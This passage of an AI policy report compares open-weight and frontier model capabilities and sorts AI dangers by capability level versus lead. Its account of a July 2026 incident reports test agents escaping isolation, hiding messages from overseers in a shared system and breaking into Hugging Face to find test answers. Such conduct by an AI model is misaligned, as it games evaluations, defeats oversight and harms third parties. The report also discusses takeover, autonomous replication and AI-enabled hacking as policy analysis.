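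CAISI used other tests and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but behind the April models. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

Two other estimates are a little longer than four months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates a model by how long human experts need for the tasks it completes half the time, and puts GLM-5, from February 2026, 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October 2026. The followers may have fallen further behind after April, or the estimates may differ because they use different tests. GLM-5.3 was still capable enough to be dangerous. For roughly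 $1,000 each, it built working one-click attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

### Models that run at home

The largest open-weight models need data-centre chips. CAISI, for instance, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. It had published no update by late November 2026, but its later scores allow a rough check of that finding.

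Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. Alibaba's hosted version scores 144.9 on the ECI. Closed models had passed that level by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 with a score of 147.3, so the small model was about ten months behind. The finding still held in early 2026, but narrowly. Compression can reduce a model's ability, and if Qwen's score were at the bottom of its uncertainty range, the lag would be about thirteen months. If the pattern continues, a home computer will run something as capable as Mythos Preview by around April 2027.

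### Why the estimates differ

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, first half of 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, first half of 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4–5 months |
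| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network (GLM-5.2) | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

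The lag on private tests is almost twice as long as on public ones, probably because developers can train for a public test. Some do so by accident, when they fail to remove the questions from their training data, and others do it on purpose. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a developer can easily raise a public score by building practice environments that closely resemble the test. Their own combined score ranks Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, yet they prefer Fable for their daily work.

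CAISI's software tests show the same pattern within a single evaluation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 6 percentage points. On PortBench, a secret test in which models rewrite a program in another language, its lead was 36 points. On its own uncontaminated test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had said the model's coding ability lay roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

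Private tests may also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results, and still found the large gap on PortBench. The longer lag estimates are probably more accurate for practical work.

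Long tasks can also widen the gap, as AISI's network attack did, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. The tester's budget matters too. In the time-horizon study, GPT-5.3 Codex could at first complete half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. When the testers gave it 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to ten and a half hours. The newest models are the hardest to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports for the abilities that matter in AI research.

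The sources also disagree about the trend. AISI found a narrowing gap in hacking, while the comparison of 17 benchmarks shows a gap that has grown since DeepSeek-R1. Cloutier and colleagues argue that followers catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. After o1-preview began the era of reasoning models, an open-weight model matched it in 8.5 months. After Opus 4.5 began the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), an open-weight model matched it in 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and followers needed six months to match that score, so the halving depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. Three eras are also very few points for a trend. None of this evidence suggests that the lag is about to disappear or soon reach several years.

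### Three things "the lead" can mean

A developer's lead can be measured in months, in capability points, or as a share of the world's compute. These measures can move in different directions.

When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the best closed model on Epoch AI's list was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points. The time lag, counted from when a closed model first reached Kimi's level, grew by only those three days.

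Over longer periods, the gap in points is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of the frontier. Suppose the leader gains 15 points in the first year and then 30 points a year, while a follower stays exactly four months behind.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 115 | 110 | 4 months | 5 |
| 14 | 120 | 112.5 | 4 months | 7.5 |
| 16 | 125 | 115 | 4 months | 10 |
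| 24 | 145 | 135 | 4 months | 10 |

These rates are realistic. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models improved by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year from then until Mythos Preview. In the example, the follower also doubles its speed, four months after the leader does. New dangerous abilities then reach the public twice as often, while the leader's advantage over the public in ability grows. A steady lag in months can therefore hide both a faster failure of (a) and a stronger (b).

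The lag in months matters most to people who want to know how long they have to prepare, while the gap in points matters more in a direct contest with the leader. A point may not be worth the same at every level, however.

The gap in training compute can be far larger than the gap in scores or time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If those estimates are right, Moonshot came within 2 points of GPT-5 in less than six months with about an eleventh of the training compute.

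### Who has the compute

According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories get only part of that capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, rather than how much they own, measured in multiples of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

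| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These totals cover research, training and serving customers. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and in 2025 the company split it roughly evenly between research and serving customers. The intervals overlap too much to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute.

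The leading laboratories still use less than half of the world's AI compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that most of it probably goes elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. By this measure the lead of the top few is probably growing. But a cloud company with spare capacity can also rent it to a follower, so concentrated ownership does not by itself keep followers out. (How compute divides between the United States and China matters mainly to the debate about slowing down.)

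### What the leaders have not released

Every lag above is counted from when testers could first use the closed model, which may be long after its developer had it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be about 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days, and counting from the end of training would make that lag 289 days, or nine and a half months. Followers also finish their models before they publish them, so the gap between the developers may be smaller than that. The 289-day figure is the right one for someone who has to wait for the follower to publish its weights.

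METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a partial view of what one leader has in private. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a four-month lag leaves a follower as many points behind as a lag of about seven and a half months used to.

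Unreleased models contribute to this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who sees only public models would therefore underestimate how fast the frontier is moving.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

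METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. If the estimate is right, the leader's unreleased models are helping it stay ahead, which could defeat the argument for convergence. Followers can also use AI in their research, but their best models are months older and they have less compute to run them.

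Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

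## Dangers that depend on capability and dangers that depend on being ahead

A lag of four to ten months gives hospitals, software companies and governments that much time to prepare for what open-weight models will be able to do. It gives them no warning of a harm that starts with the leading developers, so its value depends on the type of danger.

A level-dependent danger is a harm that becomes possible once an actor has a certain capability, whoever is ahead. A lead-dependent danger is a harm that requires, or arises from, being far more capable than everyone else. Both terms are new to this report. Level-dependent dangers grow as claim (a) fails and more actors become capable, while lead-dependent dangers last as long as claim (b) holds, so the split case has both.

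### Sorting the main cases

A danger is level-dependent if the actor who would cause it could still do so after ten other developers overtook them while their own capability stayed the same.

| Danger | What changes if ten others move ahead | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a poorly defended target | Very little, unless somebody uses the better models to fix the target | Level-dependent |
| Biological misuse | Very little, because a better model may not produce a cure in time | Level-dependent |
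| Loss of control over the strongest system | Others have stronger systems that can help to contain it | Mostly lead-dependent |
| AI that improves AI | The actor still speeds up, but through territory that others already know | Mostly lead-dependent |
| Seizure of power by whoever leads | Others can resist | Lead-dependent |

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. If this happens with the best system in the world, nobody has a better one to use against it. Using AI to improve AI also requires a certain level of capability, so followers will eventually be able to do it. But a leader that speeds up its research this way may develop abilities that nobody has learned to test for or contain, while a follower develops abilities the leaders have already dealt with. The leader may also turn a small head start into a large one,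 as in Bostrom's takeoff example.

Being ahead can cause harm even when nobody uses the lead against anyone. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer who doesn't test rigorously may discover some of a model's dangerous capabilities only after release, and the first developer to reach a capability can't learn from anyone else's accidents with it.

### Cases that are harder to sort

Suppose a developer some months behind the frontier releases a misaligned model that can copy itself to new machines, pay for or steal the computing power it needs, and resist removal. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. The copies can do damage even though better models exist elsewhere, so this form of losing control is level-dependent. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay otherwise fairly tolerant of open release, says it would probably be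 bad to publish the weights of a model with this ability.

It is less clear whether such a model could take over the world. The defenders would have stronger models and far more computing power, and they would have known about the ability for months. A takeover would therefore still seem to need a lead or very passive defenders, although the model could be a permanent nuisance that costs billions a year without either. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more worried, and lists the release of a catastrophically dangerous model among the events that could end governments' ability to restrain AI development. Barnett adds that such a point of no return may be impossible to recognize in advance.

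An attack that works only until defenders catch up can start as a danger that depends on being ahead and become one that depends on capability. While only the best model can find a certain flaw in a web browser, the danger depends on the lead, because a rival with an equally good model could find the flaw and report it. Once the browser's developers publish a fix, much weaker models can work out what the flaw was, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then exposed to many attackers. Weak attackers can also use access that a strong one has gained. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one AI model continued a break-in that a different model had started, which saved time and money.

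These attackers need to be ahead of their victim, which is much easier than being ahead of everyone. The same is true of some seizures of power. An army faction with the twentieth-best model might overthrow a government that has no comparable AI. The danger to that government depends on the faction's level of capability, although taking control of the whole world would still require a lead over everyone else.

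### Expected harm when many actors are capable

For level-dependent dangers, the expected harm in a year is roughly

$$H = N \times p \times D \times s$$

*N* is the number of actors with the capability, *p* is the chance that each attacks during the year, *D* is the damage an attack does if nothing stops it, and *s* is the share of attacks that defences fail to stop. For criminals who attack repeatedly, *p* can instead be the average number of attacks per actor. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate (*N* times *p*), success rate (*s*) and severity (*D*).

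In an example with invented numbers, 2,000 criminal groups can run an AI agent that breaks into company networks. Each group has a 5% chance of attacking this year, defences fail to stop 30% of attacks, and each attack that gets through does $2 million of damage. The expected harm is 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.3 × $2 million, or $60 million.

Then a follower releases an open-weight model that does the same job, and the number of capable people rises tenfold to 20,000. Most of the newcomers are merely curious, and those who do attack are less skilled, so the average chance of attacking falls to 2% and the average damage per successful attack to $1 million. The expected harm is now 20,000 × 0.02 × $1 million × 0.3, or $120 million. This is double the earlier figure, and defences that let through 15% of attacks instead of 30% would cancel the increase.

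Nonproliferation is meant to keep *N* small, and resilience is meant to reduce *s* and *D*. Threats of arrest reduce *p*. Once a model's weights are public, *N* cannot come down again, so policy can only reduce *p*, *s* and *D*.

AI agents may raise several of the factors at once. RAND's researchers found that people with little skill can now have an agent write and run attack scripts, which raises *N*. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), agents also make it profitable to attack the many obscure systems that criminals used to ignore, because agents can adapt to unfamiliar systems with little human help. That raises the number of attacks per group, and those systems are probably among the worst defended.

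An average can be a poor guide to a harm that must not happen even once. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year, if the actors decide independently, is

$$1 - (1 - ps)^N$$

If each actor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking and defences fail half the time, the chance of at least one successful attack is 0.5% with ten actors and 39% with a thousand. The unilateralist's curse is a similar effect among well-meaning people who each decide alone whether to take a risk. Real attackers also copy one another, so a first success could make others more likely to attack.

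In a rare attempt to quantify the harm from biological misuse, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models could give that help. The estimate starts from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, and assumes that such open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%.

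Those inputs give a little over 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. The author says pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning rare, extreme events account for much of the total, so the higher figure isn't necessarily a mistake. But nobody knows *p* for bioterrorism to within a factor of ten, so the result is similarly uncertain.

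The author nevertheless does not campaign against releasing such models. He or she puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thinks that open weights reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and by showing the public what AI can do. This position accepts a harm that depends on capability, measured in deaths each year, in exchange for a lower chance of a harm that depends on being ahead. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends mostly on the 30% estimate, and a reader who puts the risk of takeover at 1% should probably reach the opposite conclusion.

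### Attack and defence in software and biology

The offense-defense balance is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. It largely determines *s* in the formula. The best-known analysis for AI, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), examines how the balance shifts when both sides invest more. This question is useful for AI because much of what AI does is supply more of something that already exists, such as hours spent searching for software flaws.

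Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws. In each, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In an invasion, the defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole line.

A simplified version for software shows why. A program has ten flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *q*, and so does the defender, who fixes whatever turns up. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, and the chance of that is

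$$1 - \left[1 - q(1-q)\right]^{10}$$

When both sides search badly (*q* = 1%), the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. The attacker's success rate rises to 94% when *q* is 50%, then falls back to 9% when *q* is 99%, because the defender misses very little.

If AI raises *q* for both sides at the same pace, attackers succeed more often at first and less often later. Defenders can do better in the split case. If they use a frontier model that finds 99% of the flaws while attackers use an older one that finds 50%, the attackers succeed only 5% of the time. Pilz and colleagues hope for a similar effect when they suggest that leaders use their best models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

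The simple version leaves out how slowly people install fixes, and it assumes that nobody writes new code with new flaws. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A criminal needs a working exploit, whereas a hospital may need three departments to agree before anyone can restart a server. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars have argued for decades over whether hacking favours offense or defense and seem to lean towards offense.

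Defenders look worse off in biology than in software. Software companies can copy a fix to a billion machines overnight at almost no cost, but a vaccine takes time to design, test, manufacture and inject, and the virus spreads in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also point out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern isn't universal, since some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour offense.

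Far fewer people can carry out a biological attack than a digital one, because it takes more than good advice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. AI that can guide a beginner through the laboratory work would therefore be more dangerous than AI that only has more biological knowledge. In software, *N* is large, *s* could fall a good deal, and most attacks do limited damage, while in biology *N* is small and *D* could be enormous. A few months' warning helps software companies, which can use it to fix flaws, much more than it helps health authorities that have no vaccine to make.

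### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) generalizes the worry about cheap attacks. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes mostly to luck, since nobody checked beforehand whether an invention would be one. For example, if anyone had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, cities might not have survived the twentieth century.

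The argument has these premises:

- Technological development continues.
- Somewhere along the way it yields capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely under present political conditions. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.
- Those conditions, which Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, are that states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, that the world cannot reliably solve its global coordination problems, and that people have a wide variety of motives, including a few who would destroy the world.

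Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization very likely, unless civilization leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger from the household bomb depends entirely on the level of capability. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that come from powerful states, such as when a technology rewards whoever strikes first. These could arise among equals, so they don't require a single leader either.

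One objection is that the motive to cause great damage may be rare. In a comment on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a reader points to a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier invited people to invent terrorist plots that do great damage cheaply. People had plenty of ideas, yet real terrorists rarely do anything of the kind. The author replies that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the estimate. That seems right for a weapon that could start a pandemic, but much less so for weapons that kill a few people at a time.

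Another objection is that the urn also contains defences, and the hypothesis implies little about the order in which technologies are drawn. Bostrom accepts this and favours developing protective technologies first. If the leaders in AI stay months ahead and use the time well, the world could have a defence by the time the attack becomes easy to carry out, but only where a defence is possible.

The most serious objection is that the remedy could itself be a catastrophe. To stop every individual from using a black ball, states would need extremely effective preventive policing, and Bostrom imagines a version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. A government with that power might become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges this risk but thinks it might be worth taking in some worlds. Nobody knows whether ours is one of them, so the hypothesis is a better reason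 to look for black balls early than to build such a surveillance system now.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the tools as agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model carry out a break-in step by step. Security testers built such frameworks to probe their clients' defences. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

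The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is the clearest official statement linking the attacks to the spread of capabilities, but it covers two channels. A reseller provides unauthorized access to a company's hosted model, which may be one of the best in the world. Closing down resellers and keeping weights private would each address only one of these channels.

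According to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no novel weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. In terms of the formula, there are more attacks, but each is no more damaging than before. The agency also says that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may not be. Even so, Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on.

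Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) cited officials who said that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, with over a thousand in the core of the Linux operating system in a single month, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both reports can be true, because the autumn attackers mostly used old weaknesses and may not yet have started using the newly discovered ones.

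Two other pieces of evidence are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was more than seven times higher than in the spring. Observers suspect that AI was used in many of the cases. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

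Breach counts and target lists don't show which models the attackers used. A single flaw in a popular product could also produce hundreds of breach reports at once. The timing fits the spread of open-weight models, since GLM-5.2 had matched a leading closed model at hacking in June, but it fits the arrival of easy-to-use frameworks equally well. An earlier Lawfare article makes open-weight models a more plausible explanation. According to the article, they had become extremely useful for orchestrating attacks, even though they were still worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. The autumn attacks needed that kind of orchestration.

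### Predictions about terrorism

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first large AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and one of the researchers, explained the work in an interview (Pazzanese 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). The researchers count an event as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, thresholds they took from laws on frontier AI.

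Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a frontier closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction is broad, since most models a terrorist could use fit one of these descriptions, but it would be wrong if the attackers got past strong safeguards. It implies that a developer will probably make the decisive mistake, when releasing or protecting a model, and that attackers could use a leader's model as well as a follower's.

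Terrorists already use AI. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer study, reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in combat and daily operations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This is consistent with the Belfer study. Hundreds of small improvements to ordinary terrorism are far more likely in any given year than one attack that kills thousands, but both dangers depend on AI's capability rather than on who is ahead.

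### A harm that began at a leading developer

In July 2026 the damage came from a leading developer. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

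The trouble had started in May, during training, when OpenAI ran many copies of the model as separate agents, each with its own task and no permission to communicate. The agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared system for installing software, and they used flaws in the same system to reach the internet. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the system in early July without realizing what the notes meant, and within days the agents had a new place to leave messages.

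The agents were trying to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer on 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents looked for solutions on other companies' computers. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading software would require more. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR's independent investigation found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

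The damage was small. The agents obtained some private data and many passwords and keys from Hugging Face and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but they did not affect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI still calls the incident a warning shot.

The incident's origin depended on the developer being ahead. A frontier developer was giving a new model tasks that no model could do, with reduced safeguards, to find out what it was capable of. Neither rules about open weights nor export controls would have prevented this. But the harm did not require a lead over everyone. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model, reproduced one of the attacks, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The next incident of this kind could begin at a follower with a smaller security team, though that follower will have been able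 to read about this one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same motives and greater ability could take over the entire internet as a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also worries that AI that builds its own successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. These dangers reinforce each other because faster progress leaves less time to correct a fault before the next model inherits it. The forecast is one executive's judgement, but similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, suggest that the problem behind the July incident is not OpenAI's alone.

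### Whether restricting spread concentrates power

Letting as few people as possible have dangerous models reduces level-dependent dangers but increases a lead-dependent one. Somebody has to decide who may have the capability and enforce that decision, and those allowed to have it become stronger relative to everyone else. A company or government that alone has the best AI could use it to watch opponents, replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, and stay in power indefinitely. Restriction can also deprive people of protection. For decades the American government tried to limit the spread of strong cryptography, which now secures nearly every bank payment.

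In the split case, spread does little to remove the lead. A citizen with an older model can't do much to check a government with a much newer one. Spread still helps somewhat, because outside researchers can study the model and the public learns what AI can do. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* says this awareness makes an AI-assisted coup less likely. But a closed model that anyone can use gives the public much of the same knowledge.

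Restrictions can also be narrow. A developer that removes virology or hacking data from an open-weight model withholds a few skills and still competes with the leaders in everything else. This hardly concentrates power, unlike a licence that only three companies can obtain.

The leaders' power needs separate limits in any case. Outside evaluators can work inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, and laws can require many people to agree before anyone uses a system for policing or war, much as states divide control over nuclear weapons. These checks work only if some institution can make the leader comply. The case for letting capabilities spread is strongest when one government both enforces the restrictions and controls the leading project, because the checks are weakest then.

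## Agreements among leading developers to slow down or pause

Outside evaluators and divided authority would limit what the leading developers can do with their best systems. The developers could also agree to build those systems more slowly. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, and a pause stops it for a time. The argument for either has four premises:

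1. The gravest dangers arise first at the frontier.
2. Only a few developers are there.
3. Those developers can verify that the others are keeping to the agreement.
4. Followers will not overtake them during the slowdown.

If all four are true, a handful of companies can give everyone more time to prepare, and nobody has to find or persuade the hundreds of other groups that work on AI.

The spread of older capabilities does little to weaken the premises that the danger starts at the frontier and that few developers are there. The developer of the strongest system has no better one to help contain it, and the developers with the most compute are still the most likely to build AI that improves AI. Verification gets harder as more parties join an agreement, but hundreds of followers don't make it harder unless they have to join too. The premise that followers won't overtake a leader that slows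 down is doubtful. They can use distillation, theft and published research to gain from the leader's progress, so the leader may not be able to stay slow for long.

### The proposals of 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They turned to government because every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

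Amodei's September essay turned the idea into a plan with three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
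- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown within a day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

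On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the law would require embedded evaluators. (The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommends similar steps.) The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and the government would pace the frontier. Amodei favours doing this by blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

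The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up the arithmetic on their chips, which is uncontroversial. The other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei would set the limit through a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities, and a government agency could extend the wait.

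Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. But Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *L* is the loss per token, then

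$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 6 means that a model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to six equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so each limit would set the lowest perplexity a model may have.

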